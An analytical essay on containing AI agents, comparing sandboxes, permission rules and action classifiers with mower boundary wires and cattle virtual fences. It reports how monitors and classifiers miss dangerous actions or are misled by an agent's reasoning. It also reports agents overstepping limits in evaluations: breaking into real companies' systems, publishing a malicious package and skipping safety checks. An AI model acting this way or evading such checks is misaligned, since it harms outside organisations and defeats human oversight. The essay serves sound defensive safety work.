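Developers have published error rates for software that approves actions, but apparently not for sandboxes. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes running automated monitors over records of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. They did find configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs, so readers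 can't calculate a rate. It does report that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, which measures convenience rather than containment.

### Rules checked before each action

Written rules can limit what an agent does inside the sandbox. Before each action, a program checks the proposed command against the rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. For the database task, the rules might let the agent read any table and delete those whose names begin with "temp", but require it to ask before deleting anything else. If the colleague's table is called "temp_prices", the rules let the agent delete it without asking.

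In his 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James Anderson called such a checker a reference monitor and set out three requirements. The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A rules file that the agent can edit is not tamper-proof. Claude Code has also failed to check every access. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which the program acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust them, and has since made it wait for the user's consent.

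Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Suppose an employee lists the tables an agent may delete and forgets one. The agent can't delete that table, and the employee soon discovers the omission. If the list instead names the tables the agent must not delete, nobody may notice an omission until the agent has deleted the table.

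Current products don't always follow this principle. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial documentation site, Claude Code stops when its sandbox is unavailable only if someone has changed a setting. Users also weaken the rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program, whatever it does to the database.

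A rule that makes an agent ask permission works only as well as people review its requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. To measure how carefully people read these prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than employees whose own work was at stake. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes stayed the same.

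### Trained limits and action classifiers

Developers also train the agent itself to stay within its limits. They can give it practice tasks that it cannot complete legitimately and reward it only for stopping. An agent that has learned this well would list the leftover tables and ask the employee which ones are still in use. But if it misjudges the request, its training will not prevent the deletion.

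This kind of limit is weakest when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending out secret credentials. Claude complied in 24 of the 25 times the company repeated the request. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network connections would have prevented this, because the instruction appeared to be what the user wanted.

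A classifier is a separate model that judges the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, it answers permission prompts in place of a person. File reads and edits inside the project don't need its approval. Most other actions go through a quick yes-or-no filter, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

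If the agent proposed deleting forty tables, the classifier should refuse, because "tidy the test database" doesn't specify which tables to delete and a deletion may be impossible to undo. But it could still wrongly allow the deletion. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat an employee's approval to delete one table as approval to delete the other thirty-nine.

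OpenAI, another AI developer, puts its reviewer at the edge of the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works freely inside the sandbox, and a second agent reviews each request to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The product documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the boundary. If the test database is inside the sandbox, the reviewer never examines the deletion of the colleague's table.

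The developers tested these checks on different sets of dangerous actions:

| Check | Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's staff sessions | 17% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
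| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to the database task because it comes from real agents overreaching in real work. But it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 30%. It also partly reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage let more dangerous actions through but cut false alarms to 0.4%, which means 40 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850.

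The comparison with people is more favourable. Suppose an agent attempts something clearly dangerous once in 1,000 actions. At the rates in Anthropic's study, the human testers would let one through about every 1,160 actions, and auto mode would let one through about every 9,100. For a user who clicks "approve" without reading, the classifier is a clear improvement. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

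Ambiguous requests may produce far more misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reach the classifier. "Tidy the test database" is also ambiguous, so the employee shouldn't count on the 11% from the test with obvious dangers.

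One evaluation helps separate the effect of the agent's own training from that of the classifier. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer made much more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. OpenAI has released a newer version of its reviewer since the test. Because the ten repetitions of each attack were not independent, Anthropic's perfect score on 72 scenarios shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios would usually succeed.

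### Four intrusions during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and entered another company's systems, an incident that the independent evaluator METR investigated in August. Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, in records that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

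All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each one, the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, called the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

The test environment should have been sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected, so the models could get online without breaking out of a sandbox. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed until the July review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed either.

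The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, but didn't forbid them to use the internet or list which systems the exercise covered. Without isolation or a rule, only the models' training could keep them out of other people's computers. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the limits as instructions and monitor each run as it happens.

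In the January incident, a second control, the command for abandoning a task, also failed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use it after accidentally making its target unreachable, then tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it entered an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing budget.

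The models held different mistaken beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it in four runs. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. When Anthropic questioned the model at points along the record of that run, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 also treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and never called them simulated.

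After its target shut down on schedule, an internal research model ran tests to check whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. The model assumed that neighbouring systems were other contestants' targets and broke into one. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the company off limits and stopped.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided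 that the internet was simulated.

That belief was reasonable at first. Anthropic had told the model that it was offline, and security exercises often imitate real systems.

The belief became much harder to defend as the run went on. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the earlier history, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The research model did better, but it still counted 31% of its evidence as real, while fresh copies counted 66%.

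The company also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record after editing what it had just seen. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence of a real target raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. A false belief can't fully explain what the model did, because it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by its original route.

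For Opus 4.7, evidence about permission mattered more. In replays, it went on to access the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read from the system. An explicit message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

But instructions can quickly lose their effect. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the model had taken three turns since. An employee who tells an agent at the start of a task to leave the production database alone can't be sure it will be as likely to comply an hour later. Giving the agent a password that doesn't work on that database avoids this problem, because the restriction doesn't weaken over time.

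In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. In September, it regretted relying on those descriptions and identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense "knew" that its targets were real, because Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence.

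### Would a classifier have stopped them?

Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier over the three incidents from its first report. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier was instructed not to block legitimate security exercises, which the research model's actions closely resembled. Auto mode stops the agent after twenty refusals, but at a 7% refusal rate the agent would attempt nearly 300 actions before being stopped, and a single action can delete a database.

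Another of Anthropic's monitors, which checks records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning as well, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. This supports keeping the agent's explanations away from auto mode's classifier. Withholding them doesn't help in every case, though, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written down the harm it had done.

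Anthropic also changed the trained limit before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version on tasks that teach a model to accept a legitimate obstacle and another version without those tasks. Staff found the second version much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

Newer models do better in simulations of the incident. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

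In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no isolation failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found newer models less aggressive but disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may recognise that someone is testing them. If they recognise tests, a good test result would be weak evidence of how the agent will treat the company's production database.

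## Does the argument carry over from mowers to AI agents?

The argument about AI agents resembles the one against wire-free mowers:

1. A failed limit is easier to detect when a machine senses it at the boundary than when software infers it from a map or a model.
2. Developers often confine AI agents with rules that software must interpret and with trained judgement.
3. Therefore, these methods contain agents less securely than enforced isolation would.

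The conclusion also assumes two things that aren't on the list: that enforced isolation, such as a sandbox, works like a boundary wire, and that an agent, like a mower, doesn't try to get past its limits.

### Detecting a failed boundary

The claim about detection is mostly right for mowers, but sensing the wire at the edge is only part of the reason. Wired mowers may move only while they receive the wire's signal, wherever they are on the lawn, so they detect a dead wire.

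A sandbox that has been set up wrongly normally lets forbidden connections through without raising an alarm. In the four intrusions during security tests, the internet was open by mistake. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic didn't find the January case until August.

The difference between signal loss and silent error therefore carries over to agents, but it doesn't favour isolation. A dead boundary wire is a signal loss, while a missing sandbox is a silent error. Interpreted limits can fail either way. If the program that checks an agent's actions crashes, the surrounding software gets no answer and can hold every action until the checker restarts. If the checker misjudges an action, the software acts on the wrong answer.

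Developers could give a sandbox something like the wire's constant signal. A small test program inside it would keep trying to reach a forbidden address, and the agent could work only while those attempts failed. With one test a minute and one action every five seconds, the agent could take about 12 actions before the test detected an open connection. The test would cover only the addresses it tried, so it could miss a gap elsewhere.

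### How much agents rely on judgement

Programming agents, at least, do often depend on rules and judgement. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Unless those users have also set up a sandbox, the agent's own training is almost the only limit on what it does.

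Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that updates a live website, for example, needs network access, so it can't be fully isolated.

### A sandbox is closer to a wall than to a wire

A boundary wire contains a mower only if the mower responds to it. The closest equivalent for an agent is a notice that access is forbidden. In Anthropic's replays, such a notice made Claude Opus 4.7 less likely to go ahead but didn't always stop it.

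A sandbox blocks an action whatever the agent decides, just as a garden wall stops a mower whose software has crashed. If the agent concludes that it has permission, that the target is imaginary or that the rule doesn't apply, the connection still fails. Working isolation is therefore stronger than the boundary wire it was compared with, which supports the argument's conclusion.

But the wall around an AI agent is software, and it usually has permitted ways through. A mower can't open a locked gate, and it goes through an open one only if its route happens to lead there. An agent can read the documentation for the access controls, look for credentials and write a program that exploits a flaw in the software. Whether this matters depends on how hard the agent tries to get out.

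### Wrong about the surroundings

An AI agent that mistakes the real internet for a simulation is like a mower with a wrong satellite position. Each may act sensibly given its error, and neither raises an alarm. Just as better brakes would not help the mower, a rule against attacking real systems would not help the agent, because it treats the systems it can reach as simulated.

Mowers and AI agents are less alike in what causes their errors. A reflected signal shifts a mower's estimated position by an amount that depends on the wall and the satellites, not on where the mower is heading. The agents' errors favoured continuing the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it repeatedly noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. When questioned afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge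 possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

More evidence may not correct such an error. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, then finds independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. An unbiased agent would double the odds of reality with each sign and favour reality after seven. An agent that treated each sign as only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet would need 49.

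A mower whose position may be wrong by 50 centimetres should stay at least that far from the pond. By the same principle, an agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should avoid anything that would do serious harm if it is wrong. Mythos 5 didn't do this. In the replays, stronger evidence that the target was real made little difference to its actions.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training, but it found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models and that adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. A mower manufacturer can't stop walls from reflecting signals, so the agent's error may be easier to reduce in this respect.

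### When two checks make the same mistake

The point about shared causes of failure applies directly to AI agents. One of Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue, and the same reasoning led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless.

Two checks can also share a weakness without reading the same explanation. In the study where 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the commands. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They caught 6, a gap that chance does not easily explain. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. A company that added such a reviewer behind the classifier would gain less than half the protection that the separate error rates suggest.

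### Cattle behind a virtual fence

Cattle are a harder test than mowers of a boundary that relies on a signal, with no physical barrier. A mower reaches the edge of the lawn because its route leads there, whereas cattle may have a reason to cross, such as better grass or other cattle on the far side.

In virtual fencing, each animal wears a collar with a satellite receiver. The collar plays a warning tone when the animal approaches a stored boundary and gives a short electric pulse if it keeps going. Trained animals mostly turn back at the tone. Some systems use a cable on the ground instead of coordinates. The review *Animal Welfare Implications of Digital Tools* notes that a visible cable may make learning easier.

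*Effectiveness of virtual fencing in a mountain environment* (Fuchs, Pauler and colleagues, 2025) gives the best comparison with a physical fence. The researchers kept 30 heifers on a Swiss mountain pasture for 81 days, rotating them in three groups through nine paddocks. Three paddocks had only electric wire. The other six had a virtual boundary on at least two sides and electric wire on the rest. In all, 17 animals escaped across virtual boundaries in 8 events, and 36 escaped across electric wire in 11. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the virtual fence was as reliable as the electric one.

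The totals are not directly comparable, because at any time all three groups were behind some electric wire but only two were behind a virtual boundary. Adjusted for that, there were 4.9 escape events per 100 group-days at virtual boundaries and 4.5 at electric ones. With so few events, the true virtual rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly three times the electric rate. The virtual boundaries totalled about 1.2 kilometres, compared with 3.7 kilometres of wire, and had roughly twice as many escape events per metre, though this figure doesn't account for what lay beyond each stretch.

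All the heifers that crossed a virtual boundary rejoined their group by themselves, while people had to bring back those that had crossed the wire. ABP Daily reports that the few escapees in a Canadian trial also rejoined their group. The collars in the Swiss trial switch off their warnings and pulses after an animal has ignored three warnings, and they don't give it a pulse for coming back.

Other comparisons with electric fences provide less evidence about escapes. In *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing*, no animal broke through the tape when researchers watched three groups encounter it for the first time, but some cattle in the virtual-fence groups crossed the line while learning the signals. *Virtual Fencing is as Effective as Poly-wire for Strip Grazing Stockpiled Sorghum-sudangrass* (Aquino, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared virtual boundaries with temporary electric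 fences over two winters, with fresh forage beyond the line. Steers with collars were inside 99.2% of the time, but those behind the electric fence wore no collars, so the trial can't show which boundary held better.

Trials without a physical fence for comparison report similar figures. *The Effectiveness of Virtual Fencing of Bull Calves* found that 17 calves stayed inside for 99.74% of an 89-day period, even though the boundary moved daily. *Is Virtual Fencing an Effective Way of Enclosing Cattle?* recorded four breakouts over 139 days that could not be explained by circumstances such as a badly placed fence or low-flying drones. An Oklahoma trial covered by Beef Central reported 99% compliance for sheep and 96% for cattle.

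### Better food on the other side

Most of these animals had enough to eat where they were. Colusso, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested a stronger incentive in *The Effect of a Restricted Feed Ration on Dairy Cow Response*. They placed buckets of feed 60 metres beyond a virtual line and gave 34 dairy cows four half-hour tests each. Half the cows had a restricted ration, and the rest had more than they needed.

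None of the well-fed cows reached the buckets. Nine of the restricted cows reached them in a total of 11 tests, about one in six of the tests that restricted cows took. By the fourth test, none did. The cows had relearned where the line was, but they had probably also learned that the researchers would feed them afterwards, so the fence may be only part of the reason they stopped.

Hunger doesn't always have this effect. In another University of Sydney trial, *Dairy Cattle Response to a Virtual Fence*, ten cows grazed a fresh strip of pasture on most days. On two days out of ten, the researchers kept them on the previous day's leftovers, with fresh grass beyond the line. The cows spent 89% of the trial inside, and the share was highest on the two days with less grass. They spent part of the remaining 11% in a buffer zone about 8 metres wide, which the researchers used because the collars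 didn't all place the line in the same spot.

Individual animals also respond differently to virtual fences. In *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*, Perea, Macon and colleagues (2026) fed 60 cows at both ends of their pens and used a virtual boundary to close one end at a time. The cows stayed in the permitted part 97% of the time, although hay was always available there. One cow received 34 warnings and 15 pulses in a single day, while another never triggered either. A farmer who tested the fence only on the second cow would not find out how the first responds to it.

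On the Swiss pasture, heifers triggered more warnings as the grass got shorter, and neighbouring cattle drew them across the line. Those cattle broke through an electric fence to reach the heifers, so a physical barrier can also fail when the incentive to cross it is strong.

Drewnoski and Xiong (2026), in *Can Virtual Fence Make Better Grazing Management Easier?*, advise against using a virtual boundary where even a brief crossing could create a serious safety problem. In the three Nebraska studies they summarise, every pasture had a physical outer fence, and the virtual boundaries only divided the interior. The advice is sensible for AI agents too, since a company can rely on the agent's judgement inside the test database and use isolation to keep it out of the production database.

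### Agents under pressure

Agents don't seek what lies outside their permitted area for its own sake. In the four intrusions, Anthropic found no goal beyond solving the exercise. An agent that can finish its task inside its limits may never approach them, which makes it even easier to confine than a mower.

An AI agent that can't finish its task within its limits may look for a way around them, much as a hungry cow might push through a fence. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. Another agent's command failed a safety check, so it tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic separately describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

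These agents can also plan several steps ahead, which cattle at a fence don't appear to do. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package, and a phone number to register the address. Anthropic says the model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that the package repository hadn't blocked.

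A developer calculating the risk of escape should therefore account for how many routes an agent will try. Suppose each possible route out of a sandbox has a 0.1% chance of being open by mistake, independently of the others. A program that tries one route gets out in 0.1% of runs, while an agent that tries 1,000 routes gets out in 63%. The sandbox is the same in both cases, so a developer learns little about it by testing an agent that has no reason to leave.

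Tests of containment should therefore include tasks that an agent can't complete within its limits. Before the intrusions, Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that both had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added one.

How a system responds to repeated attempts to cross the boundary also matters. The cattle collars stop enforcing the boundary after three ignored warnings, which protects the animal from repeated pulses. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after refusing three of its actions in a row. Stopping is the better choice for an agent, because a stopped program doesn't suffer and one that keeps trying may find a route that isn't blocked.

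### Limits without distance

The proof that a mower stays inside its area depends on a measured distance to the edge, so a small position error causes only a small overshoot.

How far an AI agent has strayed outside its permitted domain can't be measured in metres. An agent that changes "test" to "prod" in a database address has altered only four letters, but it could then delete every customer's orders. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing information and chose a role with full administrative control over the account. The mower safety standard's allowance of one machine length therefore has no clear equivalent for agents.

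Developers can still rank some permissions by size. Reading a table is a smaller permission than reading and changing it, and access to one table is smaller than access to all of them. Granting less than the task might need therefore works somewhat like a margin. But a small mistake can do a lot of harm, because one readable table may contain all the passwords.

Anthropic graded the harm in a sample of flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model assigned the scores and the sessions were not a controlled experiment.

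Time inside the boundary, as reported for livestock, would be a poor measure for agents because even a very short time outside can do serious harm. A steer that is inside 99.2% of the time spends about 12 minutes a day outside and may do no more than eat some grass early, whereas an agent can delete a database in less than a second.

### When stopping is too late

A mower is usually harmless once it and its blades have stopped. Stopping an agent prevents its next action but doesn't retrieve a secret key it has already published. Stopping it halfway through a change to a database may also leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish would.

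Agents still need an independent stop, but for irreversible actions it has to work before the action happens. During one long session, an agent at Anthropic tried to kill programs across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran; a monitor that read the log a minute later would have been too late to prevent the damage.

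Developers can also make more actions reversible. A database could keep deleted tables for a day before erasing them, giving the company time to notice a mistake. Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a classifier check because users can review the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Information sent to a stranger can't be taken back, so outgoing data needs a stricter check than local edits.

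### An agent that can change its own limits

Most mowers cannot redraw their own boundary on purpose, but an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that lists its permissions. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier is supposed to block such edits, along with attempts to disable logging or set up lasting access to the system.

Letting a classifier decide whether an agent may change its own permissions is risky, because one mistake can lead to more. Wrongly allowing a deletion does only the damage of that deletion, but if the classifier wrongly lets the agent widen its permissions, later actions that it would have caught may never reach it. The operating system should therefore keep the permissions file under an account the agent can't use. As with a mower's map, the software may accept tighter limits from any source, but only an authorised person should be able to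 loosen them.

Delegation creates another problem of authority, which a mower doesn't have unless it can send maps to other mowers. An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, which receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be. To a checker watching only the second agent, every such task looks like a person's request. Anthropic therefore has its classifier examine the task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

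### A limit that depends on what the user meant

The case for learned judgement is strongest when the right limit depends on the request. Suppose two employees each ask an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). One means only the copies on her own computer, while the other also means the shared copies on the company's server. The command that deletes a shared branch is the same for both, so any limit based only on the command must be wrong for one of them.

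To stay off the neighbour's lawn, the camera mower needed information that wasn't in the image, such as a stored boundary. The agent's checker needs information that isn't in the command, and much of it is in the user's messages. For the agent, judgement supplies what a fixed limit lacks, whereas in the garden the map supplied what the model lacked.

In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Isolation has the same drawback, since a sandbox can't let one employee's agent delete shared branches and stop another's unless somebody has configured the two differently beforehand.

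Some questions about what an action means can be settled by looking up a fact. Sending code to a company repository may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. Software can look up which it is, and auto mode now does. Each check like this that a developer adds leaves less for the classifier to infer.

The classifier still sometimes reads too much consent into what the user has said, and Anthropic hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. Asking the user to approve each action may not help much, because people approve nearly all individual permission requests. They are more critical of plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, though many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety. An agent that asked "Do you mean the shared branches too?" before starting might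 get a more considered answer than one that asked the user to approve forty separate deletions.

The argument's conclusion therefore holds only for limits that somebody can set in advance. If no agent on a task should ever touch the production database, withholding the password is safer than trusting a classifier to refuse, provided somebody checks that the agent can't get in without it. Where permission depends on what the user meant, isolation is stronger only because it also blocks work the user wants done, just as locking a mower in a shed contains it but stops it mowing. Anthropic's auto mode makes a similar division. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks, while less clear-cut cases are left to judgement.
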